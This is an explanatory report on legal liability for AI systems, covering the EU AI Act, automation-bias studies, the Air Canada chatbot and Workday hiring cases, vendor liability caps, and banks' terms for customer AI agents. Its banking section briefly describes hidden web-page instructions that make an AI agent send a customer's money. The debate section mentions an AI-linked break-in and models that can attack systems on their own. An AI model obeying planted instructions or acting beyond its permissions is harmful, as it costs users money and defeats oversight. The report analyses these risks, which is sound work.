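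Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's split of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer has much more influence over reviewers' tiredness, workload and training, and over whether they have to answer for their decisions, all of which also affect overreliance. Only the provider's article mentions automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier would read the same concern into the deployer's duty to assign competent people. This seems right, because otherwise an employer could give one recruiter 500 applications a day and blame the software company for the result.

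They also warn that providers may treat the duty as mere notification and add a line about overreliance to the manual. A provider could also go too far in the other direction and design its software to make reviewers distrust it. Reviewers would then reject good recommendations, which would harm the employer and the applicants.

### Impact assessments, explanations and AI literacy

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt. The assessment describes who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and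 what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. Since July 2026, deployers have been able to reuse parts of any data protection impact assessment they must prepare under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. Telling a job applicant only that the software ranked them below other candidates would not meet that standard.

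The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide one, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to remain less important than the GDPR's equivalent. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer whose recruiter approves every recommendation may therefore fall under the GDPR's stricter rules, and Article 86 matters most when a person really takes part in the decision.

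AI literacy is the only duty in this section that applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says this means documenting training but not certifying each person's competence. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

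### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the July amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and meet certain financial limits. A small mid-cap with 500 staff and a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of up to €3 million. A company with 1,200 staff and a turnover of €300 million risks up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is €9 million and the higher figure applies.

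The provision that sets these maximums does not list Articles 4, 27 or 86. Member states decide the penalties for breaching them, so an employer that refuses to explain a rejection could face different penalties in Germany and Spain.

### Strict liability comes first

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. According to its recitals, it did so because technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

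| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty, which the EU relaxed in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Right to an explanation, at least formally |
| 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for newly released products, under the Product Liability Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Provider and deployer duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
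| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For almost a year, a manufacturer may have to compensate people injured by a stand-alone high-risk system that does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. For AI in regulated products, this period is nearly 20 months, although the older safety rules for those products still apply. Some product liability claims are also harder during this period, because courts cannot presume a defect from a breach of the high-risk requirements until those requirements apply.

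Deployers benefit most from the delay. The directive does not make a company liable just for using a defective product, so until December 2027 an employer that oversees its AI carelessly is mainly exposed to liability under national law and data protection rules.

Outside the public sector, older systems may stay exempt from the high-risk duties for longer, until their design changes significantly. A system's age is judged by when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore be supplied to new customers in 2029 without those duties, as long as its design had not changed significantly. This gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid redesigning them afterwards, even when a redesign would make them safer.

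The same exemption affects the right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* says the right applies from 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change that date. But the exemption covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions, and every system now in use reached the market before December 2027, so people will probably struggle to use the right before that month.

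### Claims for damages under German law

The Act gives an injured person no claim for damages. Anyone with reason to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains. The authority can then order changes or impose a fine.

A breach of Article 26 may still support a claim under national law. Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, a person who carelessly injures another's body, health or property must pay for the damage. If a hospital in Munich lets untrained staff supervise a dosing app and one of them approves an overdose, the patient can cite Article 26 as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done. Until the Article 26 duties begin, the hospital could reply that lawmakers have postponed them. That reply is fairly weak, because hospitals already had to train staff to use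 dangerous equipment before the AI Act.

Section 823(2) covers breaches of a law meant to protect individuals. It can compensate purely financial loss, which section 823(1) generally does not. Whether Article 26 is such a protective law is an open question. Article 14 supports the claimant because the oversight it requires aims to prevent risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A deployer could argue that the Act regulates products and leaves compensation to other laws.

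German courts have changed their minds about EU rules of this kind before. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that the EU's vehicle approval rules did not protect buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions controls against an unwanted purchase. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules do protect individual buyers. The German court then allowed buyers to claim between 5% and 15% of the purchase price from a manufacturer that had been merely careless.

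Even if a court accepts Article 26 as a protective law, the claimant must still prove that the breach caused the loss. A patient may be able to prove that the supervising nurse had no training, but be unable to prove that a trained nurse would have caught the overdose.

### What the withdrawn liability directive would have changed

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants get evidence and prove causation. A court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system if the claimant had made a plausible case and already tried to get the evidence from that provider or deployer. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

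To rely on the presumption of causation, the claimant would have had to prove that the deployer was at fault, for example because it ignored the instructions or used irrelevant data. The claimant would also have had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would then have presumed that it did. The deployer could have rebutted this presumption. For a high-risk system, it could also have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link between the fault and the output.

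The proposal would not have introduced strict liability, so a careful deployer would have owed nothing. National law would still have determined what kinds of loss a victim could recover.

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the member states. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. There was a reasonable case for dropping it, since the new Product Liability Directive already eased the burden of proof for physical injuries, though not for lost jobs or loans.

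### The dispute over reviving it

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face revived the subject. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development, which would fill a gap.

The centre-right mainly argued that Europe needs less regulation. Arba Kokalari, who had led Parliament's work on the July amendments, considers the AI Act sufficient. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had taken a similar view of the risks from autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin the week before. But the amendments postponed the duties that protect job applicants and borrowers, which weakens this argument. Its supporters have a better point about timing, because nobody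 knows yet how well the product directive's presumptions work, and a second set of rules could make companies prepare for both before a court has interpreted either.

The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Jahangir interviewed, says that those who see gaps in the law include Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP who was responsible for the directive in Parliament.

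OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That could help a company in Hugging Face's position, but not a person wrongly rejected by hiring software. It would also apply to few companies apart from the leading developers, whereas the withdrawn directive would have covered any careless employer or bank that used AI.

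### A hiring tool rejects the wrong people

Suppose a logistics company in Hamburg buys a CV-screening tool that a French company released in January 2028. Over the next year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for 40 jobs as shift managers. The tool scores each CV and produces a list of people to interview, which a recruiter confirms with a single click. The list contains 400 men and 300 women. The tool has learned to treat career breaks as a sign of unreliability, which lowers the scores of many women who took parental leave.

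The French provider had to:

- examine its training data for bias and reduce the risks to fundamental rights before release
- test the tool's accuracy and explain its limitations in the instructions
- design it so that recruiters could understand and overrule its scores
- make it record its operation automatically
- assess its conformity with the Act, register it and monitor it after release

The employer had to:

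- follow the instructions and check that the data it supplied suited the job
- assign trained recruiters with the authority to invite people whom the tool had rejected
- monitor the results, and suspend the tool and report the problem once it had reason to suspect discrimination
- keep the logs for at least six months, if it controlled them
- tell applicants that it was using the tool, and inform the works council and affected staff if employees could apply too

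Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a similar tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. In their example, the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The person in charge may reasonably doubt that a difference of one candidate proves anything. With the same rates and 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 times, and the employer should have noticed it. But the provider's threshold does not settle whether the tool broke the law, because EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage.

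If the tool rejects a woman because of her parental leave, she can ask for an explanation, complain to the authority and claim compensation under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired somebody else or why, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. Article 86 improves her position because the employer must tell her the main elements of the decision, and an answer that cites her career break would give her much of the evidence she needs.

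If she would not have got the job even without the discrimination, she can recover up to three months' pay for the discrimination itself, which is €12,000 on a monthly salary of €4,000. If she would have got it, that limit does not apply and she can also claim lost earnings, but she cannot force the company to hire her. The deadlines for claiming are short. Suing the software company instead, as applicants in the American Workday case have done, would be difficult under this statute because its compensation rules are about employers.

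Another applicant gets a low score because the tool misreads his CV and misses his diploma. He can get the same explanation, but probably no compensation. The mistake is not discrimination, and German employers are generally free to reject good applicants. If he relies on section 823(2), he has to prove that he would have been hired. With 700 people competing for 40 jobs at the interview stage, even an invited applicant had on average a 6% chance, and German law does not normally compensate people for losing a chance. The withdrawn directive would have helped him get the logs, but he would still have had to prove that the low score was the reason he didn't get the job.

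### Do people catch the errors?

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea", and experiments support him.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

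*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This figure is a share of those errors, so AI may still have reduced the total.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with a vacancy to fill, who might have been more careful.

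However, professional experience does not always help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment at the Danish job site Jobindex, describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters benefited more from a lower-quality AI. With a better one, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, probably because they stopped paying attention once the AI seemed reliable. If so, improving a hiring tool can make human oversight of it less effective.

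Being aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, which Article 14 emphasises, may not be enough to prevent it. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate AI answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Those who saw only correct suggestions scored 85%, while those who saw deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped, but it did not stop the errors from lowering scores.

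The researchers planted the errors in the studies by Dratsch, Wilson and Qazi, and some studies included far more than a good commercial product would make. Rarer errors could make real oversight harder, because a recruiter who sees one bad score in a hundred has little reason to be suspicious. But a recruiter who uses the same tool for a year can notice patterns that a participant in a one-hour experiment cannot.

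Changing the order of the work seems more promising than warnings. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it, though they liked these designs less. A provider could build this into a hiring tool by hiding the score until the recruiter has read the CV, but employers would then lose most of the time savings they buy the tool for.

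Checking individual decisions is also only one form of oversight. Nobody could have seen from a single CV that the Hamburg company's tool was inviting fewer women, but comparing the totals would have shown it. To find the applicant with the missing diploma, someone would still have had to read at least some of the rejected CVs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses a hiring system whose listed outcomes include time to hire and the later job performance of the people hired. Neither outcome shows whether the system rejected good candidates, because the employer never sees them work.

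### Incentives to check or to document

Checking rejected CVs properly is expensive. Suppose a recruiter costs the Hamburg company €45 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each of the year's 1,300 rejected CVs would cost €9,750, while clicking through them at ten seconds each would cost about €160. Suppose also that an authority has a 2% chance of inspecting the company each year, a 50% chance of recognising that the clicking is inadequate, and would then impose a €300,000 fine. The expected fine is €3,000 a year, which is less than the roughly €9,600 the company saves by pretending to check, so the fine does not deter it.

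Reading a random sample of 200 rejected CVs would be cheaper, at €1,500, which is less than the expected fine. If the tool wrongly rejected 5% of these applicants, the sample would almost certainly reveal at least one case, and if it wrongly rejected 1%, the chance would still be 87%. An employer that expects the authority to accept a sample therefore has a reason to take one.

But once the company has reason to suspect discrimination, it must suspend the tool and report the problem, and reading all 2,000 CVs by hand instead would cost €15,000. An employer that never checks for discrimination can more easily claim that it had no reason to suspect any. The authority could answer that the company had broken its duty to monitor, but only if the provider's instructions had told it what to monitor, so a provider that writes vague instructions protects careless customers.

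It is also easier to inspect documents than to check whether staff are paying attention. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises deployers that they will have to show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. This is sensible legal advice, but a company can produce training certificates and a signed oversight policy without catching any errors. Laux and Ruschemeier think it will be hard to prove automation bias from a single decision, and they expect authorities and courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records.

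Some records, such as the times of decisions, are harder to fake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest checking these times, and a log showing 1,300 rejections at ten-second intervals would be difficult to explain. A deployer may delete that log after six months unless another law sets a longer period, so an authority that inspects once every few years would see only part of the record.

Airports test their security staff by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and recording how many they notice. An employer could likewise test its recruiters by adding suitable but low-scoring CVs to the rejected pile and counting how many they pick out. Article 26 does not require such a test. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that it is hard to set a threshold for effective oversight when nobody has defined "safe enough", but an authority could compare employers' results without a threshold.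 The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Article 26. If they accept a measured catch rate as evidence of competent oversight, employers will have a reason to test their recruiters.

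## Losses between vendor, company and customer: Air Canada, Workday and contract terms

The rejected applicants in Hamburg could sue the employer, but they would struggle to sue the company that made its software. In California, a federal court has let applicants sue Workday, a vendor of hiring software, instead of the employers that rejected them. A few months before that court's main ruling, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Neither case settles how a vendor and its business customer share the cost, which depends mostly on their contract.

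### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

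Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the claimant reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The reliance was reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more trustworthy than another, and customers should not have to check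 a company's pages against each other.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are the tribunal's paraphrase, although people often attribute them to the airline. The argument would have failed for a human employee too, since an employer is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers at work. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

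The finding of carelessness is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it, an approach close to strict liability. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document containing its conditions of carriage, but did not supply the relevant part. A company that produced its contract or records of regular testing might do better.

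The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Moffatt should have received slightly more. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36, and a second addition error cost Moffatt another C$10.

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Business Law Today notes that the ruling was "not a court decision", and *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), a message to a lawyers' discussion list, describes the problem as "rather superficially analyzed". Similar cases are still likely to end the same way, because the ruling applies an old rule about misleading customers and does not depend on a new theory of AI.

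Courts have since ruled on false statements by chatbots about other people. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Walters had not proved carelessness or loss. But in September 2025, in an urgent case, the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop claiming that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. xAI's chatbot Grok had made this false claim to users of the social network X, and the court treated it as xAI's own statement.

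The two rulings do not directly conflict, because Walters wanted damages while Campact wanted only an end to the false statement. *Walters* also gives an airline little help. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes may be enough when someone asks it about a stranger's lawsuit, but a customer who asks a company about its own refund rules has better reason to believe the answer, and the company can easily check it.

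When a chatbot contributes to a physical injury, product liability may apply as well. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over a chatbot app that her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury considered the claims.

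### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through employers' websites that run on Workday's software, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

U.S. federal law prohibits employers from discriminating in hiring, and Workday replied that it only sells software. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleges that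 Workday's tools reject some candidates and recommend others, and the judge had to assume for this ruling that his allegation was true.

Lin explained the limits of the theory with two examples. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer made the choice and the program only carried it out. The maker of an email program that an employer uses to send rejections is not an agent either.

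The judge also gave an example of what could happen without agency liability. A vendor could secretly program its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who did not know about it would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

This is persuasive for secret bias, but less so for Mobley's own case. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims, which concern a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without a sufficient justification. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing about the bias, so applicants would have someone to sue even if Workday were exempt. They would have more trouble proving disparate impact, though, because one employer's 30 rejections may be too few to show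 a pattern that a vendor serving thousands of employers could find.

Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley found the jobs himself and Workday did not recruit him. She also dismissed the claim that Workday had aided discrimination by its customers, because Mobley had not identified what any particular employer did wrong.

### The collective action

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied recommendations. They must opt in to take part. Lin found that they shared a central question, namely whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older applicants. Workday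 speculated that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people, but Lin replied that widespread discrimination is no reason not to notify its alleged victims.

The standard at that stage is low. The plaintiffs had to make substantial allegations that they were in a similar position, and certification mainly let them notify others. Workday could ask the court to reverse the certification after the parties had exchanged evidence.

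Private lawsuits have become more important since the federal government withdrew from this area. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in their enforcement. The order did not stop private plaintiffs from bringing disparate impact claims.

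In June 2026, Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' later additions to their complaint to proceed. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that applicants outside California can rely on that state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. The plaintiffs can also argue that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for illness or disability, a practice that would resemble how the Hamburg tool treated parental leave.

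Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- For most of those people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them at all.
- Customers decide whether to switch the features on, and recruiters decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs report the same results from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.
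- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it.

The comparison between employers could hurt the plaintiffs because it suggests that something other than the AI features caused many of the rejections. But it relies on the plaintiffs' own accounts and does not compare similar applicants for similar jobs. The court will hear the motion on 9 March 2027, along with the plaintiffs' request to bring wider class claims over race, sex, age and disability. If Workday wins on the age claim, each person will have to sue alone, which few could afford. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

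### Two cases with a missing defendant

*Moffatt* keeps responsibility with the company that deployed the chatbot, while *Mobley* extends it to the vendor. The cases differ partly because of who was sued. The airline's chatbot supplier, if it had one, was not a party to *Moffatt*, and the employers that rejected Mobley are not parties to his case. The vendor's liability as an agent would add to the employers' own, because an employer cannot escape discrimination law by delegating its hiring. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a similar Connecticut law, in force since October, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

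An employer held liable for a vendor's discriminatory software may not be able to recover anything from the vendor under discrimination law. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable for paying women less had no right to contribution from the unions that had agreed to the pay scales. The same reasoning would probably protect a vendor, leaving the employer with only the rights it negotiated in its contract.

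### What contracts can shift

Vendors' standard terms usually give businesses little compensation for losses caused by AI errors. OpenAI's 2023 business terms capped most of each side's liability at what the business had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI also promised to indemnify businesses sued because its services infringed intellectual property, but not those sued because a chatbot gave a customer false information. Under terms like these, a company that pays €20,000 a year for a chatbot and loses €500,000 because of its errors can generally recover no more than €20,000 from the vendor.

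A contract binds only the parties to it, so these clauses have different effects on the customer and on an injured outsider.

| Clause | Effect between vendor and customer | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | The customer can recover only up to the cap | An injured outsider can still claim the full loss from the vendor if the law gives them a claim |
| Accuracy disclaimer | The customer will struggle to argue that the vendor promised correct output | It does not bind people who never agreed to it |
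| Indemnity | One party repays the other's losses | The victim can still sue either party, and the promise is worthless if the party that gave it is bankrupt |
| Ban on certain uses | A customer that ignores the ban breaks the contract | The vendor may still be liable to a victim if the use was foreseeable |

Some clauses limiting liability are unenforceable even between the parties that signed them. California law does not let a company limit its liability for harm it causes wilfully, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025). German courts generally refuse to enforce standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. They may also reject a cap on liability for ordinary negligence if the vendor broke an essential duty and the cap is far below the foreseeable loss. A business that negotiates its contract clause by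 clause gets less of this protection. The EU product directive prevents a vendor from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to people its product injures.

### Bank customers who use AI agents

Banks have used their terms to leave consumers with losses caused by outside AI agents that they allow to log in to their accounts. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login will bear the resulting losses. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the same day that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts. Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026) lists Citibank, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among the banks that have changed their terms. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect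 on 24 November, make customers responsible for an agent's actions even when it makes a mistake.

American law limits how much of this the banks can do by contract. Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments, caps a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, often at $50 or $500 if the consumer reports the problem in time. The underlying statute does not let consumers sign away that protection.

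But a transfer is not "unauthorised" if the consumer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, therefore says that sharing a password shifts liability to the customer under this rule. If a customer lets an agent pay a $900 bill and it sends $9,000, the customer probably bears the loss with or without the new terms.

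Other cases are less clear. The regulation's definition of a person covers people and organisations, not software, so a court would have to decide whether the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent. A criminal might also hide instructions on a web page that cause the agent to send money, in which case the customer authorised the agent but not the criminal. If a court treats the transfer as unauthorised, the bank's terms cannot change that.

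The customer could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but consumer terms often cap liability too. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers capped it at $100 or a year's payments, whichever was higher. Under those terms, someone who loses $8,100 through a free AI agent would recover at most $100, unless a consumer protection law overrides the cap.

### Insurers withdraw some cover

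Insurance may not cover a loss that a company cannot pass to its vendor, because insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The exclusions concern systems that generate content, so they might not apply to a program that only scores CVs.

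The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for management and professional liability policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, and could affect a consultant who used a chatbot to draft one paragraph of a faulty report. Insurers do not have to add these exclusions, so companies with otherwise similar policies may have quite different cover.

General liability insurance would not have helped Air Canada, because Moffatt suffered only a financial loss. A policy for professional errors might cover such claims, but C$812 would normally be below the deductible. Some insurers now sell separate AI cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. It might not cover a chatbot that had given wrong refund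 information from the start, since the chatbot's performance would not have declined.

### What a €20,000 cap does to the fix

A cap can remove a developer's reason to make its product safer. In the dosing example, the program causes €500,000 of expected harm a year, the developer's fix costs €100,000 and the hospital's review costs €80,000. Suppose the patients sue only the hospital, which can then claim compensation for the remaining harm from the developer, up to the cap. The hospital bears almost all the losses, so it has a reason to do the review. With the review, the expected harm is €250,000 a year without the developer's fix and €100,000 with it.

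| Cap on the developer's yearly liability | Developer's cost without the fix | Developer's cost with the fix | Does it build the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €20,000 | €120,000 | No |
| €150,000 | €150,000 | €200,000 | No |
| €220,000 | €220,000 | €200,000 | Yes |
| None | €250,000 | €200,000 | Yes |

With the €20,000 cap, the developer owes the same amount whether or not it builds the fix. Total costs are €330,000 a year instead of €280,000, and the hospital bears €310,000 of them. Even a €150,000 cap, which is more than the fix costs, is too low. To make the fix worthwhile, the cap has to exceed the cost of the fix plus the harm that would still remain, here €200,000. (With a cap that high, or none, the contract would also have to make the hospital pay for skipping its review.)

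More customers would not solve the problem. If 50 hospitals with the same losses and caps used the program, and a single €100,000 fix served them all, the developer would owe €1 million in total with or without the fix. The fix would save the hospitals €7.5 million a year, so they could easily pay for it together, but they would first have to discover that they all had the same problem.

The cap matters less if the patients can sue the developer directly, as they could under the EU product directive, because the developer then faces the full claims and builds the fix. But the developer could ask the hospital to indemnify it for everything above €20,000. If the hospital agreed, the developer would again have no reason to pay for the fix. The directive does not expressly forbid such an indemnity, since the patients would still receive their money, but a German court might refuse to enforce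 one in standard terms.

### Incentives for vendor, company and customer

Caps are sometimes reasonable. A vendor that charges €20,000 cannot promise to cover unlimited losses at every customer, particularly when one bad update could injure people at all of them at once. A better contract would keep a low cap for errors the customer could have caught and set a much higher one for defects that only the vendor can fix. Large hospitals and airlines may have the leverage to negotiate this, but small businesses usually have to accept the standard terms.

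*Mobley* gives hiring vendors a reason to compare outcomes across all their customers, which no single employer can do. It may also encourage them to make cosmetic changes, such as replacing automatic rejection with a "low match" label and leaving the final decision to a recruiter, even if recruiters almost never open the low matches. Lin's 2025 order makes such changes less useful, because under it scoring and ranking applicants may count as participating in the decision. Vendors may also prefer not to collect applicants' ages, which protects privacy but makes age bias harder to detect.

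Awards as small as the one in *Moffatt* give a company little financial reason to check its chatbot unless many customers claim. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same wrong answer, each loses C$650, and checking its answers properly costs C$200,000 a year. The check would prevent C$6.5 million of losses. But if only 1% of the customers claim, the company owes C$65,000 and saves money by leaving the chatbot unchecked. A class action, a consumer regulator or bad publicity could change that calculation. Bad publicity probably cost Air Canada more than the award.

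Bank customers have the opposite problem: they bear the whole loss but can prevent little of it. They can set a spending limit or give an agent access to a small account, but they can't measure how often the agent misreads a bill, and the developer that could measure this is protected by its own terms. Banks know more about fraud than their customers do, so blocking risky agents may prevent losses that a warning would not. Banks also have a commercial reason to block them, because they are building their own AI assistants, as Colliander notes. If a bank's own assistant sends money to the wrong person, the bank will be in much the same position as Air Canada and will find it harder to blame the customer for sharing a password.

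## Professionals who rely on AI: lawyers and doctors

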